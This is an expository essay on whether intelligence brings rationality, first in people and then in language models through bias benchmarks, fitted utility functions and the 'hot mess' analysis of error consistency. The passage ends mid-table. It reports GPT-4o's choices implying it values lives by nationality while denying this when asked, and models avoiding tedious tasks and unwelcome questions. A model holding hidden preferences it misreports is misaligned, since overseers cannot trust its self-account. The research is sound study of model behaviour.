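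This result has not held up well. In 2023 Michael Stagnaro, Ben Tappin and David Rand reported no association between numerical ability and politically motivated reasoning in a large, nationally representative US sample. It is safer to conclude that intelligence gives little protection against myside bias than that it makes the bias worse.

### Why combining tests raises the correlation

Burgoyne, Mashburn and colleagues (2021), in *Understanding the relationship between rationality and intelligence*, found a much stronger relationship. They tested 331 people aged 18 to 35 from Atlanta, about half of whom had been to college. Participants took ten tests of cognitive ability and four of rationality:

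- **The conjunction fallacy.** Participants read about Linda, who sounds like a feminist activist, and decide whether she is more likely to be a bank teller or a bank teller who is active in the feminist movement. The second cannot be more likely, because every feminist bank teller is also a bank teller.
- **Base rates and stereotypes.** A researcher picks someone at random from a group of 996 women and 4 men, and the description sounds like a man. Participants say which sex the person is more likely to be.
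- **Base rates and diagnosis.** These problems resemble the one about the virus.
- **The Wason selection task.** Participants choose which cards to turn over to check a rule, for example that every card with an A on the front has an even number on the back. Most people try to confirm the rule and overlook the card with an odd number, which could refute it.

Burgoyne and colleagues then estimated the correlation between two latent variables, general intelligence and rationality. A latent variable is something that nobody can measure directly but that researchers infer from what several tests have in common. Any one test score also reflects luck, tiredness and the wording of the questions. This noise differs from test to test, so it makes the correlation between two tests lower than the correlation between the abilities behind them:

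observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of test 1 × reliability of test 2)

A test's reliability is the share of the variation in its scores that is not noise. The stereotype test had a reliability of only .46, while Raven's matrices, a pattern puzzle common in IQ testing, had a reliability of .81. The two correlated at .33. Correcting for noise in both tests, by dividing .33 by √(.46 × .81), or about .61, gives an estimated correlation of .54.

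The full model, which used many tests at once, also gave a correlation of .54 between intelligence and rationality, so the two share about 29 per cent of their variance (.54 squared). When Burgoyne and colleagues forced the correlation to be 1, the model fitted the data much worse, so the two variables were not the same.

Much of the apparent conflict with Stanovich and West disappears when similar measures and similar groups of people are compared. Their correlations of .20 to .35 are for single tasks, often taken by university students, whose IQ scores vary less than those of the general population. In 1998 they combined several rationality tasks into one score, which correlated with SAT scores at .53. They had long argued for a "rationality quotient", or RQ, to be used alongside IQ, and in 2016 they and Toplak published a 20-part test in *The Rationality Quotient*. Scores on it correlated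 at about .70 with a short test of verbal ability.

Even a correlation of .70 leaves plenty of intelligent people who are not very rational. If both abilities follow a bell curve, the proportions are as follows:

| Correlation | Where a figure of this size comes from | People of above-average intelligence who are below average in rationality |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Myside bias, approximately | 50% |
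| .20 | Single reasoning tasks, lower end | 44% |
| .35 | Single reasoning tasks, upper end | 39% |
| .54 | Latent variables in Burgoyne and colleagues | 32% |
| .70 | The 20-part rationality test | 25% |

With a correlation of .54, people in the top one in 740 for intelligence would on average be only in about the top one in 20 for rationality.

Burgoyne and colleagues see their results as support for Stanovich's claim that rationality tests measure something that other tests don't. After they removed the effect of general intelligence, the rationality tests still had something in common, which could be a habit of reflection, knowledge of probability, or merely the similar format of the questions. Burgoyne and colleagues also cite research in which people who made poor decisions on such tests had more bad outcomes in life than others with equal scores on pattern and reasoning puzzles.

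Control of attention seems to explain part of the link between intelligence and rational thinking. In one of the tests, a star flashes on one side of a screen and participants have to look at the other side, where a letter appears for a tenth of a second. People who are good at this are also better at rationality problems, presumably because both require them to resist their first impulse. But people with higher ability do not always need to resist it. In a study by Thompson and colleagues that Burgoyne and colleagues discuss, the first, intuitive answers of higher-ability people were more often right.

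The Atlanta study's main weakness is that its analysis leaves out the diagnosis problems, on which the people who did better on everything else gave answers further from the correct one. Stanovich and West had found the same in 1998. Burgoyne and colleagues dropped this test because it would have made the rationality score hard to interpret, so their latent variable reflects only the tests whose results agreed, and it mostly measures skill with probability.

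They suspect that confusing questions caused this. It may also be that people who half understand a problem do worse than people who guess. The correct answer to the virus problem is 2 per cent. Someone who has no idea and says 50 per cent is off by 48 points, while someone who understands the description of the test but forgets the base rate says 95 per cent and is off by 93.

### Whether rationality tests are really IQ tests

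Timothy Bates, a psychologist at the University of Edinburgh, went further and argued that this kind of rationality is simply general intelligence. He used data from 1,570 Australian twins (Dolan 2025, *Twin study suggests rationality and intelligence share the same genetic roots*). The twins took tests of vocabulary, number and pattern, along with the Cognitive Reflection Test, a short set of problems with tempting wrong answers. In the most famous problem, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, the bat costs a dollar more than the ball, and the test-taker has to work out the price of the ball. Many people say ten cents, but the answer is five, because with a ten-cent ball the bat would cost $1.10 and the two together $1.20.

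A forum summary, *Cognitive rationality is heritable and lies under general cognitive ability*, which shares its title with the paper, sets out the three possibilities that Bates compared:

1. Rationality is completely separate from intelligence.
2. The two overlap, but rationality includes some problem-solving ability of its own.
3. Intelligence accounts for everything that rationality tests have in common with other tests.

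The third fitted best. Identical twins share nearly all their genes and fraternal twins about half, so Bates could also estimate how much of the variation in each score was genetic. Scores on both kinds of test were strongly heritable, and much of the overlap between them was genetic. Bates concluded that the Cognitive Reflection Test is "a great little IQ test".

A loading is the strength of the link between a test and a latent variable. Participants in an online discussion, *Study suggests that "rationality" can be used to measure one's cognitive ability*, read the reflection test's loading on general intelligence from the paper's diagram as .70. If they read it correctly, intelligence accounts for about half the variation in the test (.70 squared is .49), and the rest is noise or something particular to the test.

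The same discussion gives .93 as the genetic correlation between rationality and intelligence, but this is probably a misreading. The squares of .93 and of .37, the figure quoted for the environment, add up to almost exactly 1, as we would expect if the two numbers measured how much genes and environment contribute to general intelligence alone. If so, about 86 per cent of the variation in general intelligence among these twins was genetic, and .93 does not directly measure anything about rationality.

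Bates and Burgoyne disagree partly because they chose different tests. In the Atlanta data, the three rationality tests loaded on a general factor at .45, .31 and .20, all well below .70. Solving the bat-and-ball problem takes a little algebra, which is close to what IQ tests measure, whereas the Linda problem needs no calculation. A study with only one short rationality test also can't easily detect a separate ability, because such an ability would show up as something that several rationality tests share.

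Grimm and Richter (2024) gave 299 people four such tests, which covered cognitive reflection, logical arguments with believable or unbelievable conclusions, misleading ratios, and problems like the one about Jack and Anne. They found a general factor of rational thinking, which helped predict students' academic success better than scores on reasoning puzzles alone.

Evidence from outside the laboratory gives Bates some support. *IQ, genes, and miscalibrated expectations* (2025) links low IQ to less realistic expectations, which may help explain why people with low scores often make poor financial decisions. So intelligence probably improves people's beliefs about their own lives as well as their answers to puzzles.

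### Who decides what is irrational

In a 1994 exchange with Stanovich, the psychologist Robert Sternberg attacked the idea of dysrationalia, asking in his title whether it might be "an example of itself". Stanovich had pointed to well-educated people with bizarre beliefs. Sternberg objected that somebody has to decide which beliefs are irrational, and that a psychologist might end up diagnosing anyone who disagreed with him.

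One reply is to test how people reason rather than what they believe. The answer to the virus problem, for example, doesn't depend on anyone's politics or religion. But even problems like this can depend on the judgement of whoever sets them. In one of the stereotype problems, Kurt works long hours on Wall Street and wears Armani suits. He comes from a group in which people who live in farmhouses outnumber those who live in condos by about 332 to 1. The official answer is that he probably lives in a farmhouse. Burgoyne and colleagues point out that a reasonable person might think this description is about 300 times as likely to fit someone in a condo as someone in a farmhouse, which would make the two answers almost equally probable.

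Stanovich and Toplak found a clearer example in their own questionnaire. Some of its items asked whether people should revise their "beliefs" in response to evidence. Other researchers used short versions made up largely of these items and found that more religious people scored much lower on open-mindedness, with correlations of around −.6 or −.7. Stanovich's group had usually found correlations of −.25 to −.40 with the longer versions.

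The word "belief" caused the problem, because a religious person is likely to take it to mean belief in God, while a secular person is likely to think of something that matters much less. When another group of researchers replaced "belief" with "opinion", the correlation weakened from −.42 to −.20. Stanovich and Toplak admit that the problem had not occurred to them, perhaps because everyone who wrote the items was secular.

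Sternberg had feared roughly this, although the researchers found and corrected the mistake. Their error still suggests caution about measures of open-mindedness, and about any score of how reasonable a mind is when the people who write the test all share an outlook, but it doesn't undermine the problems that have a provable answer.

No rationality test of this kind assesses a person's final goals, so someone could answer every question correctly and still want a nuclear war.

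### Why the correlations may not hold for other minds

A correlation describes the population in which it was measured. Everyone in these studies had a human brain, and most had gone to school in a rich English-speaking country. Healthy development, good attention and years of education can each improve a person's performance on both pattern puzzles and probability problems, so the two abilities rise together. A machine may have nothing that affects both abilities in this way. People who can multiply large numbers in their heads are usually good at other kinds of reasoning too, but a pocket calculator can multiply them without having those other abilities.

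The studies also compare different people at one time, so they don't show what happens as one mind becomes more intelligent. Fast typists, for example, tend to make fewer mistakes than slow ones, yet almost any typist who speeds up will make more. Nobody has substantially raised the intelligence of a group of people and measured whether they became more rational. Even that experiment would cover only the range of human ability, and a linear trend within that range might not continue beyond it.

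Psychologists chose these problems because people often get them wrong. A mind with different weaknesses might solve all of them and fail in ways that nobody has thought to test. Researchers who give the same problems to language models also have to account for how widely the bat-and-ball problem and its answer appear online.

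## Experiments on the choices and preferences of language models

In 2023 Binz and Schulz reported that GPT-3, an early language model from OpenAI, gave the same wrong answer about Linda and the bank that most people give. Researchers have since given newer models many of the tests that psychologists devised for people. They have also asked models to choose between thousands of pairs of outcomes and looked for a pattern in the answers. In this research a preference is a tendency to choose one thing over another, so the results do not depend on whether a model feels anything.

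### Bias tests from psychology

*Rationality Check! Benchmarking the Rationality of Large Language Models* (Zhou, Wang and colleagues, 2025) gathers puzzles, questionnaires and games from six fields and compares models' scores with published results for people. The better models, including GPT-4o and DeepSeek v2.5, beat the average person on the Cognitive Reflection Test and on scientific reasoning. They were also less prone than people to most of the decision-making biases in the benchmark, which covers framing effects and the conjunction fallacy.

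Some biases persisted in these models:

- the illusion of control, or overestimating one's influence over chance events
- belief bias, or judging an argument by whether its conclusion is believable
- the better-than-average effect
- one form of base-rate neglect, in which a vivid anecdote outweighs relevant statistics
- the bias blind spot, which intelligence does not reduce in people either

Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that some of these problems may have been in the models' training data. The scoring also depends on contested ideas of what is rational. In a single round of the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player gains by betraying the other, the benchmark rewards betrayal. When the game is repeated endlessly, it rewards results that players can reach by cooperating. A model that always cooperates therefore looks irrational in the single round and rational in the repeated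 game.

Many newer models write out intermediate steps before they answer, which developers call reasoning or thinking. If biases come from answering too fast, as Stanovich's account of the cognitive miser suggests, writing out these steps should reduce them. Kraishan (2026), in *The Long Road to the Same Answer*, tested this idea on seven models with thirty management decisions. Each decision had two versions that differed only in a detail that should not affect the answer, such as a number mentioned in passing. Models answered on a scale of 7 or 11 points. If the average answer on an 11-point scale moves from 5 to 8 when the number appears, the bias score is (8 − 5) / 10 = 0.3. The score is positive if the answer moves in the same direction as people's answers do, and negative if it moves the other way.

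Only anchoring, the pull of an irrelevant number on a judgement, ran in the same direction as in people. Framing had the opposite of the effect it usually has on people. Loss aversion, confirmation bias and the tendency to stick with a failing project were also reversed in all seven models, though less reliably. Perhaps the models detect a textbook bias and overcorrect. Whatever the cause, an observer who expected either rational answers or human mistakes would have been wrong.

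Reasoning did not reduce the shifts. With GPT-5.1, for example, the average shift in either direction was 0.30 with reasoning and 0.24 without, a difference that could be chance. More reasoning did not reliably reduce the shifts either, although some models did little of it. GPT-5.1 wrote only about 118 tokens (words or pieces of words) of reasoning per question, however much Kraishan allowed. Telling models to restate every number before answering lowered anchoring on all five anchoring problems, but five problems are too few to be sure of the effect.

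*Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments* (2026) reviews other studies of anchoring, whose results conflict. Huang and colleagues found less anchoring in larger models and in reasoning models, and Takenami and colleagues found less in reasoning models negotiating prices. But Lou and Sun found that anchoring persisted in stronger GPT models, even when they told the models to ignore the anchor.

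Reasoning helps more when a model can calculate the answer. *Sparks of Rationality* (Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues, 2026) tested several families of models on the von Neumann-Morgenstern axioms, and the models satisfied them more often with thinking switched on. With thinking on, a small Qwen3 model came close to maximising expected winnings and showed little of people's extra dislike of losses. But it strongly favoured a gamble with known odds of 50 per cent over one with unknown odds, even though the wording was meant to be neutral between them. When a prompt told it to feel mild fear, it refused every gamble, however good the terms.

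### How researchers fit a utility function to choices

To find out what a model prefers more generally, researchers show it two short descriptions, such as "You receive a pet parrot" and "AIs gain the legal right to own property". They ask which state of the world it would prefer and accept only "A" or "B" as an answer. After thousands of such questions, they look for a set of numbers that would explain the choices:

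1. They ask about each pair several times, in both orders, and record how often each outcome wins. The order matters because many models favour whichever option comes first, or whichever comes second. A model that always answers "A" ends up with a 50 per cent share for everything and looks indifferent.
2. They assume that each outcome x has a utility that varies from one question to the next around an average, μ(x), with a variance of σ²(x).
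3. They search for the averages and variances that best reproduce the recorded shares.
4. They test the result on pairs that they left out of the fitting.

Psychologists call this a Thurstonian model, after Louis Thurstone, who proposed it in the 1920s. The probability that x beats y is

P(x beats y) = Φ( (μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ²(x) + σ²(y)) )

Φ turns the gap between the averages into a probability. If the two variances add up to 1, a gap of 0 gives 50 per cent, a gap of 1 gives 84 per cent and a gap of 2 gives 98 per cent. Suppose a parrot has an average utility of 1, a kayak 0 and an umbrella −1, each with a variance of 0.5. The parrot should then beat the kayak 84 per cent of the time, the kayak should beat the umbrella equally often, and the parrot should beat the umbrella 98 per cent of the time. If the first two results hold but the umbrella usually beats the parrot, no set of averages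 can fit all three.

### Whether larger models are more consistent

*Utility Engineering* (Mazeika, Yin and colleagues, 2025) applied this method to 500 outcomes and 23 models. It measured capability with MMLU, a test of general and academic knowledge. More capable models were more decisive, meaning that they more often chose the same outcome when a pair was repeated in a different order.

Larger models also had more transitive preferences. Given three outcomes, a model that chose at random between each pair would have circular preferences (such as A over B, B over C, and C over A) a quarter of the time, because two of the eight possible patterns are circular. In the largest models, the figure was below 1 per cent. A single utility function also predicted larger models' choices more accurately, and the value they put on a gamble was closer to the average value of its possible results.

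Mazeika and colleagues also found some sign of these utilities inside the models. They trained a simple formula to predict an outcome's utility from a model's internal activity, and it worked better on larger models. They also asked the models open questions, such as which painting they would save from a fire in a particular museum. The largest models named the option with the highest fitted utility just over 60 per cent of the time. That is well above chance when there are many paintings, but the utilities still failed to predict many of the answers.

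The fitted values were sometimes disturbing. GPT-4o's choices implied that it would give up about ten American lives to save one Japanese life. When asked outright, the same model may deny that it values one country's people more than another's, so an observer who relied on its own account could miss this pattern.

One result complicates the claim that larger models are more coherent. Mazeika and colleagues offered models $1,000 now or a different sum later, and found that a hyperbolic curve described larger models' choices better than smaller ones'. Someone who discounts the future hyperbolically may prefer $1,000 today to $1,100 in a month, yet prefer $1,100 in thirteen months to $1,000 in twelve. After a year, they will want to reverse the second choice. People discount in much the same way, and economists usually regard this as inconsistent over time. But someone who discounts this way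 can still have transitive preferences on any given day, like the man who does not care about future Tuesdays.

### What happens when one option gets better

In *Incoherent Values?*, Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026) argue that it is too easy to fit a utility function to a fixed list of choices. They wanted to know whether a model's preferences carry over to new cases. If a model really prefers A to B, it should also prefer an improved version of A to B.

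The researchers took statements from the earlier study and built a ladder of seven versions of each, from worst to best, with the original in the middle. A ladder about a recession, for example, might run from a deep slump to a barely noticeable dip. After checking the ladders with human reviewers and another language model, they kept 100. Each model then compared every version in every ladder with 30 fixed statements, making each comparison 20 times.

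This gives 3,000 curves per model, each showing how often each of the seven versions beats one fixed statement. A curve passes if it never falls. A curve with win rates of 10, 20, 30, 50, 60, 75 and 90 per cent passes, but it would fail if the fifth rate were 45 instead of 60. The score, which Ajayi and colleagues call strict monotonicity, is the percentage of curves that pass.

| Model | Score without reasoning | Score with reasoning |
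|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-Nano | 25.3% | 58.2% |
| GPT-5.4-Mini | 54.1% | 74.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 41.3% | 58.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76.0% | 80.1% |
| Nemotron-3-Super | 71.9% | 74.0% |
| GLM-4.5 | 79.5% | 70.7% |

When models compared two steps of the same ladder directly, they chose the better one about 97 per cent of the time, so the failures do not come from confusion about which version is better. A model may therefore prefer step 5 to step 4, step 4 to some fixed statement, and that statement to step 5. Chadwick and colleagues, whose work Andrews cites, have found that money pumps work on such circular preferences in language models.

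Within the GPT-5.4 family, reasoning mattered more than size. The smallest model with reasoning beat the largest without it, and the middle-sized Mini beat the full GPT-5.4 both with and without reasoning. Ajayi and colleagues suggest that developers may make small models more consistent by training them on the outputs of larger ones. But outside this family, reasoning added only a few points for Claude Opus 4.6 and Nemotron, and GLM-4.5 did worse with it.

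A single dip fails a whole curve, so the scores make the two models look further apart than they are. If a model had the same independent chance of avoiding a dip at each of the six steps, a score of 74.3 per cent would mean that it avoided a dip about 95 per cent of the time, and a score of 58.6 per cent would mean about 91 per cent.

A model that always chooses the fixed statement, however good the alternative becomes, has a flat curve and also gets a perfect score. This can be reasonable, since no increase in a personal bank balance has to outweigh a war. But Claude Opus 4.6, which had the highest score, also had notably flat curves. In the GPT-5.4 models, switching reasoning on raised the score but reduced the share of curves with a clear upward trend. Reasoning may have made these models more decisive, so that fewer answers changed from one step to the next, without making them better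 at weighing one consideration against another.

Models with reasoning did best on ladders about life and species, where 89 per cent of curves passed on average, and much worse on personal freedom (39 per cent) and religion (43 per cent). Ajayi and colleagues suggest that models reproduce the disagreements in the texts they were trained on. This explanation is plausible, but only three ladders were about personal freedom and only one was about religion.

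### Choosing a task and then doing it

None of these choices has consequences for the model that makes it. Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026), in *AI Revealed Preferences*, had 20 models choose between two tasks and then begin the one they had chosen. Some choices were between questions to answer, mostly real ones from Quora, and others were between pieces of professional work.

On the questions, more capable models had fewer circular preferences. The correlation between capability and the rate of circles was −0.67, so capability accounts for about 45 per cent of the variation between models (0.67 squared). Part of this correlation reflects position bias. Wang and colleagues repeated the analysis without the models that would pick the option in their favoured position at least 76 per cent of the time when two options were equally attractive. The correlation among the remaining 14 models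 was −0.60. When they compared only the models' rankings, it was −0.43, which could easily be due to chance. For the professional tasks, the correlation after the same exclusion was only −0.25.

Wang and colleagues prefer the figures for all 20 models because they consider circular choices incoherent whatever causes them. They are right if the concern is that a model could be exploited by a money pump. But the figures are weaker evidence that intelligence makes a mind's aims more consistent, because a model can choose in circles by tending to pick the first option, without having conflicting aims. More capable models may simply have lost that tendency.

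The preferences themselves would have been hard to predict from knowing only that developers train models to be helpful assistants. In one experiment, models could choose a short or a long version of the same job, such as 20 or 40 temperature conversions, or 20 or 40 crossword clues. They chose the short version more often for tedious jobs than for creative ones of the same length, and this difference was larger in more capable models.

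Models also avoided questions whose honest answers would be unwelcome. Their favourite questions were ones the researchers had built from what models write when they can write anything, which tends to be abstract reflection. Writing quality might explain that last preference, since models also favoured well-written questions, and questions built with a language model's help may be better written than ordinary ones from Quora.

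### The effect of order and irrelevant options

Position bias can be extreme. In *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, Buchanan and Foster (2026) gave 12 models pairs of investments, each with an expected return and a measure of risk. The models had to answer with a single token, so they could not reason first. When both investments were identical, most of the models nearly always chose the same position, whereas a model with no position bias would choose each position half the time.

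This is harmless when the options are identical, and Buchanan and Foster removed its effect from most of their other tests by averaging over both orders. Every model then preferred an investment with a higher return and lower risk. The models' preferences were also largely transitive. Claude 4.5 Haiku scored lowest, with consistent preferences in 85.7 per cent of the relevant sets of three investments, and four models scored 100 per cent.

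The models did much worse on a condition called the independence of irrelevant alternatives, which is different from von Neumann and Morgenstern's independence axiom. Under this condition, adding a third investment that is worse than the other two should not change how strongly a model favours one of those two over the other. The score is 2 / (1 + r), where r is the factor by which the odds between them change. If a model chooses A three times as often as B, but chooses them equally often after the worse option is added, r is 3 and the score is 0.5.

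Average scores ranged from 0.122 for Gemma 4 to 0.920 for Llama 3.1 8B. A fifteenfold change in the odds would give a score of about 0.122, and a change of one sixth would give about 0.920. But the Llama model responds about forty times less strongly than Gemma 4 to the same difference in value, so its odds had less room to change. Any model whose choices depend little on the value of the investments will score well on this test. The extra option also tends to change the strength of a preference more than its direction, so it mostly affects choices that were already close.

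Shoppers can be influenced in a similar way, and marketers exploit this by listing an overpriced option to make another look attractive. Language models are also sensitive to other parts of the context. Wen, also cited by Andrews, found that giving a model a role, such as economist or biotechnology expert, made its spending choices much less consistent.

All 12 models disliked risk, but to very different degrees. Buchanan and Foster describe this with a simple utility function:

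V = μ − β(σ² + μ²)

Here μ is the expected return in per cent, σ is the standard deviation, which measures risk, and β is the dislike of risk. Consider a cautious investment with a return of 5 and a standard deviation of 10, and a bolder one with 10 and 30. Qwen 3 8B has a β of about 0.003, which makes the cautious one worth 4.6 and the bolder one 7, so it should take the bolder one. Ministral 3 8B has a β of about 0.011, which makes them worth 3.6 and −1, so it should take the cautious one. Buchanan and Foster also changed Llama 3.1 8B's attitude to risk by training it towards two values of β that they had picked in advance. Its later choices matched both closely.

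### Whether a preferred outcome makes a model try harder

People will usually work harder for something they want. Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, tested whether the same is true of language models. They first fitted utilities for seven models in four areas: saving the lives of people of different religions, saving people of different nationalities, saving animals of different species, and enacting political policies. The utilities predicted an average of 94.4 per cent of the choices held back from the fitting, and at least 88.9 per cent in every area.

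The models then wrote essays, summaries of grant proposals, reports on technical failures, and translations from Chinese. The prompt described a competition in which a sponsor would fund a certain outcome if the model's entry won. The outcome ranked high among that model's own preferences in one version of the prompt and low in the other. Three language models judged each pair of entries without seeing the promised outcome.

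If preferences worked as incentives, the entries written for a high-ranking outcome should have won more often. Over 8,400 pairs, they won 51.2 per cent of the comparisons that did not end in a tie, which is no better than chance. Zhou and Ackerman used the same tasks and judges to test other changes to the prompt:

| Change to the prompt | How often the entry with the change won |
|---|---|
| A high-ranking outcome instead of a low-ranking one | 51.2% |
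| An added appeal to make a great effort | 76.8% |
| "You are a world-class essayist" (or translator, and so on) instead of "a skilled" one | 61.2% |
| A harmful cause instead of no promised outcome | 40.5% |

An appeal for effort improved the results in 25 of the 28 combinations of model and task, so the models could clearly write better than they did by default, and the judges could tell the difference. Larger gaps in utility did not improve the writing. Letting the models reason before writing the essays did not help either. The models wrote no better with the prospect of saving 1,000 lives than in a competition with nothing at stake.

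The models wrote worse when the money would go to a harmful cause, so they did not ignore the sponsor's promise altogether. This counts against the objection that they did not believe in the sponsor. But developers train models to refuse harmful requests, and this training may reduce the quality of their work without any weighing of outcomes. Training may also teach models to do a job equally well whoever benefits, as a good translator would, so a real preference could have no effect on the quality of the work.

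Some preferences carry over to behaviour. In earlier work that Zhou and Ackerman discuss, Slama and colleagues found that models' preferences matched the advice they gave about donations and the requests they refused, but had mixed effects or none on how well they performed tasks. Unlike writing a good essay, giving advice and refusing a request resemble answering the questions that researchers use to measure preferences, because they are choices.

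### Why the results differ

The five studies of preferences count different things as failures:

| Study | What the model does | What counts as a failure |
|---|---|---|
| Mazeika and colleagues | Chooses between two unrelated outcomes | Preferences among three outcomes form a circle |
| Ajayi and colleagues | Compares seven versions of a statement with a fixed one | A better version wins less often than a worse one |
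| Wang and colleagues | Chooses a task and begins it | Preferences among three tasks form a circle |
| Buchanan and Foster | Chooses an investment without reasoning | A worse third option changes the odds between the other two |
| Zhou and Ackerman | Writes something to win funding for an outcome | A preferred outcome does not improve the writing |

Differences between the models cannot explain all of the disagreement, because two of these studies tested GPT-5.4-Mini and its results varied with the measure. Its fitted utilities predicted about 94 per cent of its held-out choices, but on the ladders only 54 per cent of its curves passed without reasoning and 74 per cent with reasoning. It also wrote no better for outcomes it preferred.

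Circles are rare because three outcomes picked from a list of 500 usually differ a great deal in value, so a little inconsistency seldom changes which one wins. Neighbouring steps on a ladder are closer in value, so dips are frequent. In the Thurstonian example, an outcome with a lead of 2 wins 98 per cent of the time, while one with a lead of 0.1 wins only 54 per cent of the time. Ladders also give a model six chances to be inconsistent. Ajayi and colleagues set their models to give the most likely answer each time, which removes most random variation, but small differences in wording can also make choices inconsistent. So a model could have a stable ranking of very different outcomes and still contradict itself about similar ones.

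The range of models matters too. Mazeika and colleagues compared models of widely different ability, including small ones that may barely have understood some of the questions, so some of the improvement they found could come from better reading comprehension. The three GPT-5.4 models are closely related, and even the smallest can rank the steps of a ladder almost perfectly, so the larger ones had little room to improve in this respect.

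An easy test can also make a modest model look fully rational. In 2023 Yiting Chen and colleagues gave GPT-3.5 spending problems much like the one about apples and pears, and the model scored above 0.997 out of 1 for consistency. Andrews points out that the problems involved only two goods and relatively few budgets, so there were fewer opportunities for contradictions.

Fitted utilities best predict a model's behaviour when it chooses between clearly different options, in a format like the one researchers used to measure the utilities. They are a poor guide to close decisions, where the order of the options can determine the choice, and to how hard a model will work. Predicting what a model would pursue during hours of unsupervised work would require measuring its preferences in that setting, where it decides its own next step without being given a set of options.

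## An expert survey and experiments on whether smarter systems fail less consistently

An AI system that fails may be pursuing a goal its developers did not intend, or it may not be pursuing any consistent goal. A system with the wrong goal should keep failing in the same direction, so an observer can predict later failures from a few early ones. A system that fails at random is harder to predict, but it is less likely to carry out a long plan that nobody wanted.

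In 2023 the AI researcher Jascha Sohl-Dickstein proposed that minds become less consistent as they become more intelligent, and called this the hot mess theory of intelligence. People seem to be the most intelligent creatures on the planet, yet they change their aims and constantly undermine their own efforts, and machines might do the same.

### The 2023 survey

Sohl-Dickstein tested the idea by surveying 14 acquaintances, all of whom had or were working towards a PhD and had done research in neuroscience, machine learning or both. Four of them listed machine learning models, non-human organisms, well-known people and human institutions, 60 entries in total. Five people then ranked all 60 by intelligence, and six different people ranked them by coherence. One person both made a list and ranked. None of the participants knew the hypothesis.

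Respondents were asked to judge intelligence by capability, regardless of how well the thing uses it. For coherence, they were asked one question phrased in three ways: how well a single fixed utility function explains the thing's behaviour, how well the behaviour fits a self-consistent set of goals, and how far the thing is "not a hot mess of self-undermining behavior".

On average, the more intelligent something seemed to the first group, the less coherent it seemed to the second. This held separately among living creatures, organisations and machines. The raters also judged machine learning models to be much less coherent than living creatures of similar intelligence.

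But simple things are easier to describe as pursuing one aim. A thermostat keeps a room at 20 degrees and does little else. Google sells advertising, designs phones and runs a research laboratory, so no short description covers it all, yet it is far better than a thermostat at achieving its goals. People also excuse simple things. Nobody calls a thermostat self-defeating for heating a room all day with the window open, because it cannot close windows, but a person who did the same would look like a hot mess.

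Sohl-Dickstein raised a similar worry, that crows may be as coherent as sea anemones but do more things that people don't understand. The raters largely agreed about intelligence but differed widely about coherence, so they may have understood the coherence question differently.

The choice of entries could also have produced part of the pattern. An organisation can become well known by being clever or by sticking to one purpose, and one that does neither will rarely come to mind. So the less clever famous organisations will tend to be single-minded, even if the two qualities are unrelated in organisations generally.

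The survey is evidence about how a small group of experts use the word "coherent", but it does not measure anyone's behaviour. The experts associate intelligence with behaviour that is hard to sum up as one aim, whereas many arguments about AI risk assume the opposite. Even if the experts were right, a less coherent mind could be more effective. Sohl-Dickstein suggests that effectiveness is roughly capability multiplied by the share of it that a mind applies coherently. A mind with a capability of 10 that applies 90 per cent of it scores 9, while one with a capability of 100 that applies half scores 50.

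### How to measure whether errors are consistent

Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, replaced opinions with measurements. The team, which included Sohl-Dickstein and others at Anthropic, gave a model the same question at least 30 times and split its error into two parts:

error = bias² + variance

error-incoherence = variance / error

Bias is the distance between the model's average answer and the right one. Variance measures how widely the separate answers scatter around that average. Suppose the right answer is 100 and two models each answer twice:

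| | Answers | Bias² | Variance | Error | Error-incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 108 and 112 | 10² = 100 | 4 | 104 | 4/104 ≈ 0.04 |
| Model B | 90 and 112 | 1² = 1 | 121 | 122 | 121/122 ≈ 0.99 |

The errors are about the same size, but Model A's answers are reliably too high, while Model B's may be too high or too low. Hägele and colleagues divided the total variance by the total error across a whole set of questions. For multiple-choice questions, they used a version of the formula that works with probabilities.

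They tested Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and the Qwen3 family of open models in the summer of 2025, so the best current models are much more capable. There were four kinds of task:

- **Multiple-choice questions** from GPQA, a set of graduate-level science problems, and from MMLU.
- **SWE-Bench**, in which a model repairs reported faults in real software and automatic tests check the repair.
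- **Safety questions**, for example about whether the model would accept changes to its training.
- **A synthetic optimiser.** The team trained small models from scratch to imitate an algorithm that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a bowl-shaped function.

### Longer reasoning and larger models

On every kind of task, errors were less consistent when models reasoned longer or took more actions. In an extreme case that the team chose for its high variance, Sonnet 4 switched between two answers to a question about being disconnected almost every time it responded.

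Models reason longest about hard questions, so difficulty might explain the pattern. To check, Hägele and colleagues split each model's answers to the same question into those with more reasoning than usual and those with less. Accuracy was similar in both halves, but error-incoherence was much higher in the half with more reasoning.

This does not show that reasoning causes the scatter. When the team gave models a larger budget for reasoning, error-incoherence fell slightly in every model except Sonnet 4. A model that happens to reason for a long time may already be confused. *Another short critique of the Anthropic hot mess paper* suggests that a short argument can make only one or two of the options look plausible, while a long one can make a case for almost any of them. If so, the pattern may come from the questions and have little to do with the models.

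Averaging several answers did make errors more consistent. With o4-mini on GPQA, variance was inversely proportional to the number of answers averaged, while bias stayed the same. Averaging is little help to a system that acts in the world, because it usually cannot repeat an irreversible action.

The effect of model size depended on the experiment. On easy MMLU questions, larger Qwen3 models made more consistent errors than smaller ones. On the hardest questions, the larger models' errors were about as consistent or less so, though the trend was noisy. Google's Gemma 3 models also became less consistent with size on the hardest questions, but Meta's Llama 3 models did not.

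The synthetic optimiser gave a clearer result. As the models grew from about 47,000 to 5 million parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), bias fell much faster than variance. In other words, they learned where the lowest point was before they learned to reach it reliably.

Hägele and colleagues took these results as evidence that future AI failures may look more like industrial accidents than like the determined pursuit of a wrong goal. They imagine an AI that intends to run a nuclear power plant but gets distracted by French poetry, and the plant melts down.

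### The criticism and the reply

In February 2026, RobertM posted *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case* on the forum LessWrong. One complaint is that the measure ignores how rare errors are. A system with a variance of 0.001 and a bias of 0.000001 would have an error-incoherence of almost 1, though it hardly ever goes wrong. A broken program that gives the same wrong answer to everything scores 0, which is perfectly coherent by this measure.

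The SWE-Bench version of the formula has an even odder property. For a single software test, error-incoherence works out to be exactly the share of runs in which the model passes:

| Passes the test in | Error | Bias² | Variance | Error-incoherence |
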